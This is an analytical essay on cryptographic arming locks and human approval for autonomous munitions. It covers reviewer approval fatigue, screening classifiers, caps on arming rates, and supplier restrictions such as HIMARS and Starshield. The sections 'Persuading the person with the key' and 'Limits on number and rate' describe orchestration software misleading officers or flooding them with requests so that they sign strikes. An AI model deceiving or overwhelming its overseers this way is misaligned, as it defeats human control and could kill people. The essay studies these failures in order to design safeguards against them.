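Orchestration software speeds up drafting orders much more than reading them. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using Maven and 20 people performed about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, the software reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days.

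If an officer needs three minutes to compare a request with the video and the map, they can check 20 requests an hour. If the software sends 200 an hour, the officer has 18 seconds for each and must either leave most of them unsigned or sign most of them without a proper check.

The best evidence on how people handle large numbers of approval requests comes from programming. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 repeat reviewers over seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the study didn't measure code quality, and the AI systems may have improved enough to deserve more approvals. *AI Writes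 Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a similar change at one company, where the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment.

An approval rate alone doesn't show how often people catch errors, but a test with known errors does. Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests, though most are probably harmless. Anthropic also tested how often people catch dangerous commands. According to a summary by the software vendor Hyrax, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the general problem "approval fatigue".

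Programmers clicking through routine prompts have less at stake than officers approving strikes, so the percentages won't apply to the officers. But attention seems likely to decline over a long session in both settings, and headquarters can prepare for that.

A first step can be to limit the queue of requests awaiting human review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. Above that load, the system has to slow down, pause less important requests or bring in more reviewers. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) adds that if nobody can review a request in time, the system should wait or stop, and never approve it automatically. A fail-closed lock already does this, as long as nobody gives the software a key to clear the backlog.

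Headquarters can also measure officers' attention by mixing false requests into the queue, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests. This can be fairly safe with arming locks, because a test token could list serial numbers that no munition has, so an officer who signs it by mistake arms nothing. If an officer starts failing to catch the false requests, someone else should take over.

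Another AI system could screen the requests first. In Anthropic's test, an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people mostly missed. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making the classifier the default. For an arming lock, the screening system should be able to refuse a request but never approve one, so that a fault in it can't start an attack. The screening system could still wrongly block a proper order, and it might make the same mistakes as the orchestration software if both relied on similar models.

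### Giving the software a key

An army might let the software use its officers' keys because the officers can't keep up. If the software has only the commander's key, the staff officer must still sign. If it has both keys, it can arm munitions by itself, and the records will show two valid signatures.

Zabolotnii would rule this out for consequential actions. In his design, an AI system's output can count as evidence but never as authorization.

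*Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions* (Morrison and Whiteside, 2026) proposes a less strict scheme for power stations and other industrial plants. A person signs a grant that names the software agent, the equipment, the permitted action and an expiry time. For high-risk actions, the agent also needs a named person's signature on that exact action, and the signature can be used only once. Morrison and Whiteside describe a recorded approval as "evidence of a decision taken at a moment, not a standing token". The equipment refuses the command if anything required is missing.

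An arming lock could adopt this by having each certificate state whether the key belongs to a person or to software. The chip would require signatures from two people before it armed a munition, whatever the software had signed. The software could hold one key for narrower jobs, such as sending automatic renewals, and another that only cancels attacks. A fault in the software could not arm a munition, though it might disarm some in the middle of a battle.

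This arrangement depends on each officer keeping their key to themselves. If an officer leaves an unlocked signing device on the desk and a colleague presses the button for every request, the officer has delegated the key and no certificate records it.

### Choosing targets inside a valid order

The officers may do everything properly and still leave the choice of target to software. Token 318, in the earlier example, authorizes 24 munitions to attack armoured vehicles in a rectangle for 40 minutes. The orchestration software may send munition 607 to one vehicle and munition 608 to another, or software on each munition may select its target. The lock works the same way in both cases because neither requires a new signature.

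When an AI system recommends targets, the officers' most important decision may be what confidence level to accept. Early press reports suggested that Israeli operators in Gaza had only seconds to consider each target recommended by Lavender, an AI system. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, the commander who chose the confidence level influenced every later strike.

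A token could therefore include the lowest confidence score at which a munition may attack, so that the officers must sign for it. The chip would still rely on a score from the AI computer, which may be high even when the computer is wrong. The token could also include the version of the orchestration software and a hash of the images the officers saw. Zabolotnii, like Oktenli, would cancel an approval if the evidence behind it changed before the action. The hash would help investigators establish later what the officers had seen, but it wouldn't guarantee that the images were accurate.

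More fields don't guarantee that the lock will catch a bad order, because each field catches only a problem that somebody anticipated. Zabolotnii tested a set of strict rules for AI coding agents on 124 cases that another company's AI model had written without seeing the rules. The rules let through 35 of the 79 cases they should have stopped. No rule could block a problem that the system had no detector for.

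If the munition still has a link, requiring a new signature for each target would return the choice to the officers, but it would also increase the number of requests.

### Persuading the person with the key

An AI system may not need its own key to get a munition armed if it gives officers false or one-sided information, because the officers may then sign the authorization willingly, on trusted devices, after reading all of it.

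A field study of American military cadets suggests that AI advice can change even moral judgments. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months in a command exercise, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. Their adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing more civilians.

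Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer after receiving advice. The robot was about as persuasive as the human, changing the answers of 20 of 41 cadets compared with 10 of 21. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answer. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answer simply because they had to answer again. There were also no real lives at stake. Even so, Tossell and colleagues give good reason to doubt that an officer's signature always reflects a settled judgment.

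The best protection is for the two signers to get their information from different sources. The staff officer might use the orchestration software, while the commander watches video directly from a drone or talks to a soldier who can see the target. Suppose each officer fails to notice 40% of false requests. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 16% of them, but if they read the same false summary and make exactly the same mistakes, both miss 40%, the same as with one signer.

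Independent information is slow to get, and sources that seem independent may not be. For example, the commander's video and the staff officer's summary could come from the same camera. The lock also cannot check where either officer's information came from.

### Limits on number and rate

Since officers will sometimes sign bad orders, it makes sense to limit how much one bad order can do.

One option is to require a separate code for each munition. Suppose the two officers together have a 5% chance of noticing each false request, and stop everything once they notice one. If a single code covered 24 munitions, a false request would arm 22.8 of them on average. With 24 separate requests, the average falls to about 13.5. If the officers are less tired and notice 17% of false requests, the average is 19.9 with a single code and 4.8 with separate codes.

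These figures assume that each request gives the officers a new chance to notice. If all 24 requests rest on the same false picture, it may well deceive them every time. Separate requests are also more tiring. Hyrax reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes but approve nearly all of its individual requests. Plans may need more correction, but people may also read one plan more carefully than a long series of prompts.

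Small approvals can also hide the overall effect. Oktenli warns in his Modern War Institute article that steps that each look acceptable can add up to serious harm. An officer who approves 24 single strikes may never have considered whether to attack a village with 24 munitions. It would be better for officers to sign an overall plan first and then release the munitions in small groups, while the signing device displays a running total.

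A cap on the total number of munitions armed is more dependable because it doesn't require anyone to notice a problem. A munition can't count how many others have been armed, so something else has to enforce the cap. The signing device could refuse to approve arming more than a set number of munitions in a given time. Each officer's certificate could also list the serial numbers of the munitions that officer may arm, and each munition would check the list for its own number.

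Suppose an army has 10,000 munitions ready to launch. From 14:00 the software misleads both officers into signing everything it sends, and somebody realizes this just before 14:20.

| Limit | Most munitions armed by then |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| Both officers' certificates cover the same 48 munitions | 48 |
| Each signing device approves at most four munitions in any ten minutes | 8 |

The limits work the same way whether the software persuaded the officers, buried them in requests or changed what was on their screens. The limit in the certificate holds even if someone steals both keys, while the limit in the signing device fails if a thief can use the keys elsewhere. Neither limit makes the first eight strikes lawful or sensible, and eight mistaken strikes could kill many people. But the limits would make it much harder for a fault or deception at one headquarters to lead to an attack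 with the army's whole stockpile.

A low limit also slows down legitimate attacks. At four munitions every ten minutes, the officers would need 50 minutes to release the 24 munitions in token 318, which is longer than its 40-minute window. That would be far too slow against a sudden armoured assault. But a higher headquarters could raise the limit for a particular battle with its own signature, so the software would have to mislead an officer there as well.

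## Whether armed forces and suppliers accept locks on conventional weapons

Locks and limits help only if an army fits them and leaves them on. No army is publicly known to have fitted arming locks like these to its own autonomous munitions. But suppliers have restricted what other countries can do with several conventional weapons and with the links that guide them. Some of these cases are well documented, and others are little more than rumours.

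### Limits built in before delivery

In 2022 the United States began sending Ukraine HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. HIMARS can normally fire guided rockets with a range of about 70 kilometres and ATACMS ballistic missiles with a range of up to 300 kilometres. That December the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had modified Ukraine's launchers so that they could not fire any version of ATACMS. According to The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*, the modification would also have stopped Ukraine from firing ATACMS it obtained from another country. US officials wanted to reduce the risk of a wider war, and some feared that Ukraine might break its promise not to strike Russia with American weapons.

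Nobody has explained publicly how the limit worked. The launchers' software may have lacked the ATACMS functions. A physical block would have been harder, because the missiles and the shorter-range rockets come in pods of the same size. The Pentagon declined to discuss the launchers' configuration, so the report relies on unnamed American officials.

Gustav Gressel of the European Council on Foreign Relations told DW that the United States could remove the limit. Ukraine fired its first American-supplied ATACMS in October 2023, so either the United States had removed the limit by then or Ukraine used launchers that never had it.

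The United States also sent M777 howitzers without their GPS navigation and onboard computers. Ukraine soon installed its own systems, including GIS Arta, software that coordinates artillery. This omission was easier to overcome than the HIMARS limit because Ukraine only had to add what was missing.

Australia reportedly had a similar problem with American F/A-18 fighters. Modern Diplomacy quotes an Australian defence minister's complaint that the fighters' radar could not identify most aircraft in the region as hostile. Australia began developing its own radar warning receiver, and its programmers reportedly cracked the American codes. By 2006 it was switching to an American receiver that gave it the access it wanted. The article is an opinion piece and suggests that the receiver and the code-cracking may be the same story, so the minister's complaint is the most reliable part.

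The same article repeats a rumour that Israel stopped Azerbaijan's Israeli-made drones from launching, as a message to Turkey. Its author admits having no hard evidence and points only to how little the drones flew at a time of political tension. Drones can be grounded for many reasons, so this is very weak evidence of a remote switch.

### Starlink limits by area and by list

Many Ukrainian drones need Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to stay in contact with their operators. Whoever controls the service can therefore stop some attacks, much as the holder of an arming key could.

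The earliest reported limits on Starlink were by area. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Elon Musk ordered an engineer to shut down Starlink coverage in part of the Kherson region during Ukraine's counteroffensive in autumn 2022, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and got few explanations, according to Daily Asian Age (2025).

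People often confuse this with a story about Crimea, where, according to Walter Isaacson, Starlink coverage had not been on and Musk declined to enable it. Isaacson had first written, in his 2023 biography of Musk, that Musk ordered the coverage disabled.

Ukraine's forces can't use Starlink over Russia. Ukraine sought American approval and more than $1 billion in funding to do so, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

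In February 2026 Ukraine and SpaceX introduced the list of approved terminals described earlier. The defence ministry runs the list, and SpaceX disconnects terminals that aren't on it. The ministry's *Countering russian drones* explains that communications officers register military terminals through the Delta system, while civilians take their identity documents to a service centre. At first the ministry updated the list once a day and told applicants whose terminals didn't work to wait, according to Ukrinform's *Verified Starlink terminals operational as Russian access blocked*. A similar delay could be disastrous for a unit waiting to unlock its munitions.

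A source in Ukraine's General Staff said the cut-off led to fewer Russian attacks in some areas, bne IntelliNews reported. In *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, Kolomychenko (2026) expected "inconvenience and inefficiency" but no collapse, because Russian troops still had radios and fibre-optic cable.

Kolomychenko also describes efforts to recruit Ukrainians to activate terminals for Russia. An approved list can't detect this, because the person registering the terminal is who they claim to be. An enemy could exploit the same weakness in an arming lock by bribing an officer who held a key.

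### The speed limit that came back

In February SpaceX also disconnected terminals moving faster than 90 km/h, so that Russia couldn't use them on attack drones. Ukraine's military drones were exempt because they had special accounts on Starshield, a version of Starlink for governments. But in October many of them lost their connections.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 October | Ukrainian drones began losing their Starshield links, at speeds between 72 and 161 km/h depending on the unit and the drone |
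| 15 October | Links worked again, but only up to 160 km/h |
| 22 October | President Trump said Starlink was working in Ukraine without restrictions; a senior European official disagreed |
| 24 October | Ukraine's defence minister said the limits were gone |
| 12 and 13 November | President Zelensky reported new disruptions, then said speed limits remained along the whole front and in occupied territory |
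| 16 November | Newsweek reported that two Ukrainian soldiers said the limits were still in place |

The first-day speeds come from Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) gives a slightly different sequence, in which the limit started at 160 km/h, fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day, and then rose again. Meduza's *Starlink speed restrictions remain in place in Ukraine despite Trump's claim* (2026) covers the dispute of 22 October, and ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026) covers the minister's announcement.

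Two American officials and a Western official said the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). Musk said only the US military or the president could decide on such limits, while a senior US official said the president had never made such a request. At the time, Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Kirill Lyukov, who works on drones for a Ukrainian charity, told Militarnyi that he couldn't rule out a software fault.

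The evidence for a deliberate order in October is fairly strong, though the sources are unnamed. It is weaker for November, when, according to Zelensky, SpaceX denied any restrictions and blamed a technical issue. The Straits Times' *Zelenskiy says restrictions still in place on Starshield, hampering operations inside Ukraine* (2026) reports that neither Musk nor the US government took responsibility for the October limits.

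The limits could not have directly blocked the refinery attacks, because Starlink doesn't work over Russia, but they did affect Ukraine's air defence. Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, reports that some of Ukraine's most-used drones could travel at only half their previous speed. An interceptor needs less than four minutes to cover 20 kilometres at 320 km/h. At 160 km/h it needs seven and a half, and it can't catch a drone flying faster than that from behind. Zelensky blamed the limits for successful Russian attacks on electrical substations. He was trying to get them lifted, but his explanation is plausible because Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones that month, 12 times as many as in August.

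Ukraine had supported the original speed limit because it applied to Russia, but Ukraine didn't control the list of exemptions. Germany pays for the Starshield contract and Ukraine uses the service, but SpaceX runs the satellites and the US government decides who gets access, so neither Germany nor Ukraine could restore the connection.

By December, Ukraine was finding ways around the limits and its NATO allies wanted their own satellite systems, according to Tucker and Lawrence's *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (2026).

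### A mine that waits for an operator

The US Army's Spider munition comes closest to a lock on a state's own conventional weapons. The Army developed it to replace anti-personnel mines that explode when somebody steps on them or pulls a tripwire. Soldiers place a Spider unit on the ground with several small grenade launchers and tripwires. When something disturbs a wire, the unit alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire.

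The munition fires when an operator commands it to, rather than when a victim steps on it, so a farmer who walks into a tripwire triggers an alert and doesn't detonate a grenade. If the link to the operator fails, the munition can't receive a command to fire.

Early versions of the design also included a "battlefield override", which would have let the tripwires fire the munition without an operator. The Army later dropped this feature, but it shows how easily a munition could require a human decision in normal use and still work as an ordinary mine when commanders wanted one.

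Spider is an easier case than a loitering munition because it stays where soldiers put it, close to its operator. It also requires a person to fire it, but this doesn't mean that the person has considered the target properly.

### Shoulder-fired missiles

Governments have worried for decades that terrorists could use shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles against airliners. In 2002 attackers fired two of these missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya, but missed. The next year the G8 group of large economies agreed to examine whether new missiles could have launch controls that prevented unauthorized use.

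Exporting states have discussed making antiaircraft missiles check a code before firing, but little seems to have come of this. One obstacle is that a soldier may have only seconds to fire at a passing aircraft, so even a short delay while the missile checks the code could mean losing the shot. The states also wanted the controls not to make the missile less effective for its lawful user, which is hard to do. And controls on new missiles would not affect the hundreds of thousands that already existed.

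The idea came up again during the Syrian civil war, when rebels wanted missiles to use against government aircraft. Modern Diplomacy mentions suggestions for tactical weapons that work only within a certain area, determined by GPS, or for a certain time. Zittrain's idea of expiring weapons, discussed earlier, was similar. But a supplier that fears losing control of missiles can also withhold them, and Washington was unwilling to send the rebels any.

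### The F-35 and the Exocet

In early 2025, after the United States temporarily stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, some Europeans asked whether it could also switch off the F-35 fighters it had sold them. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that the aircraft has a kill switch, as did buyers including Belgium and Switzerland. No public evidence of one has emerged.

These denials leave some doubt, because most buyers can't inspect all of the aircraft's software. But F-35 operators also depend on the United States for spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the aircraft recognize threats, so it could cause them serious trouble without a remote off switch. If those supplies stopped, the aircraft could still fly the next day, but the fleet would gradually become less useful. Unlike a remote shutdown, this would give a buyer some time to respond.

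Argentina used French-made Exocet missiles against British ships in the 1982 Falklands War. In 2005 Ali Magoudi, who had been President Mitterrand's psychoanalyst, published a book in which Mitterrand says that Margaret Thatcher threatened Argentina with nuclear weapons unless France gave her codes to disable the missiles. Magoudi's account is the main source for both the threat and the codes.

France did help Britain by stopping further deliveries to Argentina and sharing technical information about the weapons it had sold. That information could have helped British ships detect or jam the missiles, and somebody retelling the story might easily have turned it into "codes".

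A working disabling code is much less likely. Air-launched Exocets hit HMS Sheffield on 4 May and the supply ship Atlantic Conveyor on 25 May, and an Exocet launched from land hit HMS Glamorgan on 12 June. If Britain had a code that could disable them, it did not prevent these hits. The Exocet also found its target by itself after launch, so it had no ordinary control link that could carry such a code. France could in theory have hidden a receiver in the missile, but nobody has found one.

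Buyers may still act on a suspicion like this. Modern Diplomacy quotes a 2013 Economist article in which the American arms inspector David Kay suggested that Iran had gone without Russia's best air-defence systems, probably because it feared that Russia could block their launches. If he was right, Russia lost a sale because of that fear, whether or not it could block the launches.

### What the American directive requires

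Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, doesn't mention arming codes. The department issued it in 2012 and reissued it in 2023. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a person to approve every target. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that the United States avoids the word "control" because it might imply that a weapon needs constant human input. The paper quotes an American delegation to the treaty talks as saying that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve a machine's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment". By that standard, two valid signatures on an authorization token wouldn't be enough if the officers had signed without thinking.

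Several of the directive's other requirements resemble parts of an arming lock:

- **Limits on time and area.** As described earlier, a weapon that can't keep to them must stop or ask its operator.
- **Loss of control.** Designers have to minimize failures that could lead to unintended attacks or let unauthorized people take control.
- **Anti-tamper measures.** Hardware and software need protection appropriate to the possible consequences of an unintended attack or outside interference.
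- **Lost communications.** A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle must not choose new targets when its link fails. It may attack only those that an authorized operator has already selected.

A contractor could meet these requirements with an arming lock, but also with encrypted links, ordinary software limits and testing. The rule on lost communications comes closest to requiring a fail-closed lock, but it applies to semi-autonomous weapons, so it wouldn't stop a fully autonomous munition from choosing targets after it loses contact.

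Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons that use lethal force, once before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. A government that relies on the directive to keep locks in place is therefore relying on itself not to make exceptions.

### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 the White House ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Under *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11), the update should ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the department met it.

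An arming lock would fit that wording well, because headquarters could use it to stop a unit or an AI system from exceeding its orders. But the wording doesn't require a lock, and a written rule that AI systems must obey the chain of command might satisfy it just as easily.

NSPM-11 is much more specific about outsiders, requiring contract clauses ensuring that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the national security agencies use, as quoted in LexBlog's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) summarizes the rule as barring vendors from disabling critical systems without federal approval, and adds that agencies must end contracts with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the policy.

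A manufacturer could probably still sell the Pentagon a lock for its munitions, but it couldn't keep a key that would disable them. The United States therefore refuses to give suppliers the kind of control that Ukraine had to accept over its satellite links.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command may soon have more influence over American locks than the directive does. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command, which is meant to speed up the use of autonomous weapons across all the services (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Under a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at an initial level by 1 October. The command needs legislation,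 but according to the memo Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

One command could give every service the same lock and system for delivering keys, which would be far easier than reconciling several systems later. But the memo describes the command's mission as building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and adding locks afterwards would be slow. If each munition took 30 minutes to refit, 100,000 of them would take 50,000 hours, or about a year's work for 25 people.

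### Why suppliers like locks more than buyers do

A lock benefits the supplier by letting it stop an attack if a munition falls into the wrong hands or the buyer chooses a target the supplier considers too dangerous. But if the lock wrongly blocks a valid order, the harm falls mainly on the buyer's soldiers rather than the supplier.

The buyer also has to allow for deliberate refusals by the supplier. The earlier calculation assumed that a lock would wrongly refuse one valid order in 100. If the supplier withheld all authorizations for ten days in a year, about as long as the October limits lasted, the buyer would lose 2.7% of its attacks even with a perfect lock, assuming attacks were spread evenly over the year. That is almost three times as many. The real loss could be worse, because every munition would stop at once and a supplier is most likely to withhold authorizations when the two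 governments disagree about the war.

| Who holds the arming keys | What the supplier can prevent | The buyer's main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Theft, resale and attacks it opposes | The supplier withholds authorization during a war |
| The buyer | Nothing after delivery | Its own lost or stolen keys |
| The buyer, with a fixed limit that the supplier builds in | Only what the fixed limit covers | The limit turns out to be too strict |

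The fixed limit is the most promising compromise. A buyer that knows a munition will never arm outside a certain region can decide whether to buy it and plan around the limit. The HIMARS restriction was closer to this than the Starshield limits were, because it was in place before delivery and didn't change from day to day. However, the buyer would need evidence that the supplier hadn't built in a hidden way to change the limit.

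That evidence would be hard to get. The supplier could let the buyer's engineers examine the lock's design and load their own root public key, but the buyer would still have to trust the chip factory. A buyer with enough money and skill may prefer to make the whole lock itself, or to buy a weapon without one.

### What inspectors could detect

An outside inspector could examine a munition's interlock more easily than the software that chooses its targets, because the interlock is a physical part. The inspector could test it with an inert warhead by giving the munition forged, expired and valid tokens and checking that only the valid one closed the circuit.

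Inspectors could also learn a lot about the stockpile by testing a sample. If 5% of 10,000 munitions had no working lock, a random sample of 59 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only 1% had no working lock, the inspectors would need a sample of about 300 to have the same chance of finding one.

But inspectors can sample only the munitions that a state shows them, so they could miss an unlocked stockpile in another warehouse. They also couldn't rule out a second key that opens every lock, because a munition that accepts such a key would still reject all the forged tokens they tried. Altmann's worry about software applies here too, since technicians could replace the locks after the inspectors left.

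Seals on the crates would show whether anyone had opened them between visits. The seals would work in peacetime, but an army has to break them to use the munitions. The recorders that Gubrud and Altmann proposed might then provide better evidence, if the state handed over its recordings.

The state that owns a munition can get around its lock much more easily than a captor can. It has the drawings, the factory and the secret keys, and it can take its time. It can also leave the lock intact and sign a token with no useful limits. Anti-tamper measures therefore protect only against people other than the owner.

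Existing locks therefore restrict people within a state more than the state itself. A PAL stops an American crew from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, but the American government can provide the code or remove the PAL. Spider requires an operator's decision before a tripwire can kill someone, but the Army could have kept the override.

A lock can bind the state itself only if someone outside the state holds a key that the munition needs. No state is publicly known to have accepted this for its own conventional weapons. Doing so would give a foreign government or an international body the power to disarm the state in the middle of a war, and few governments are likely to agree to that after October 2026.
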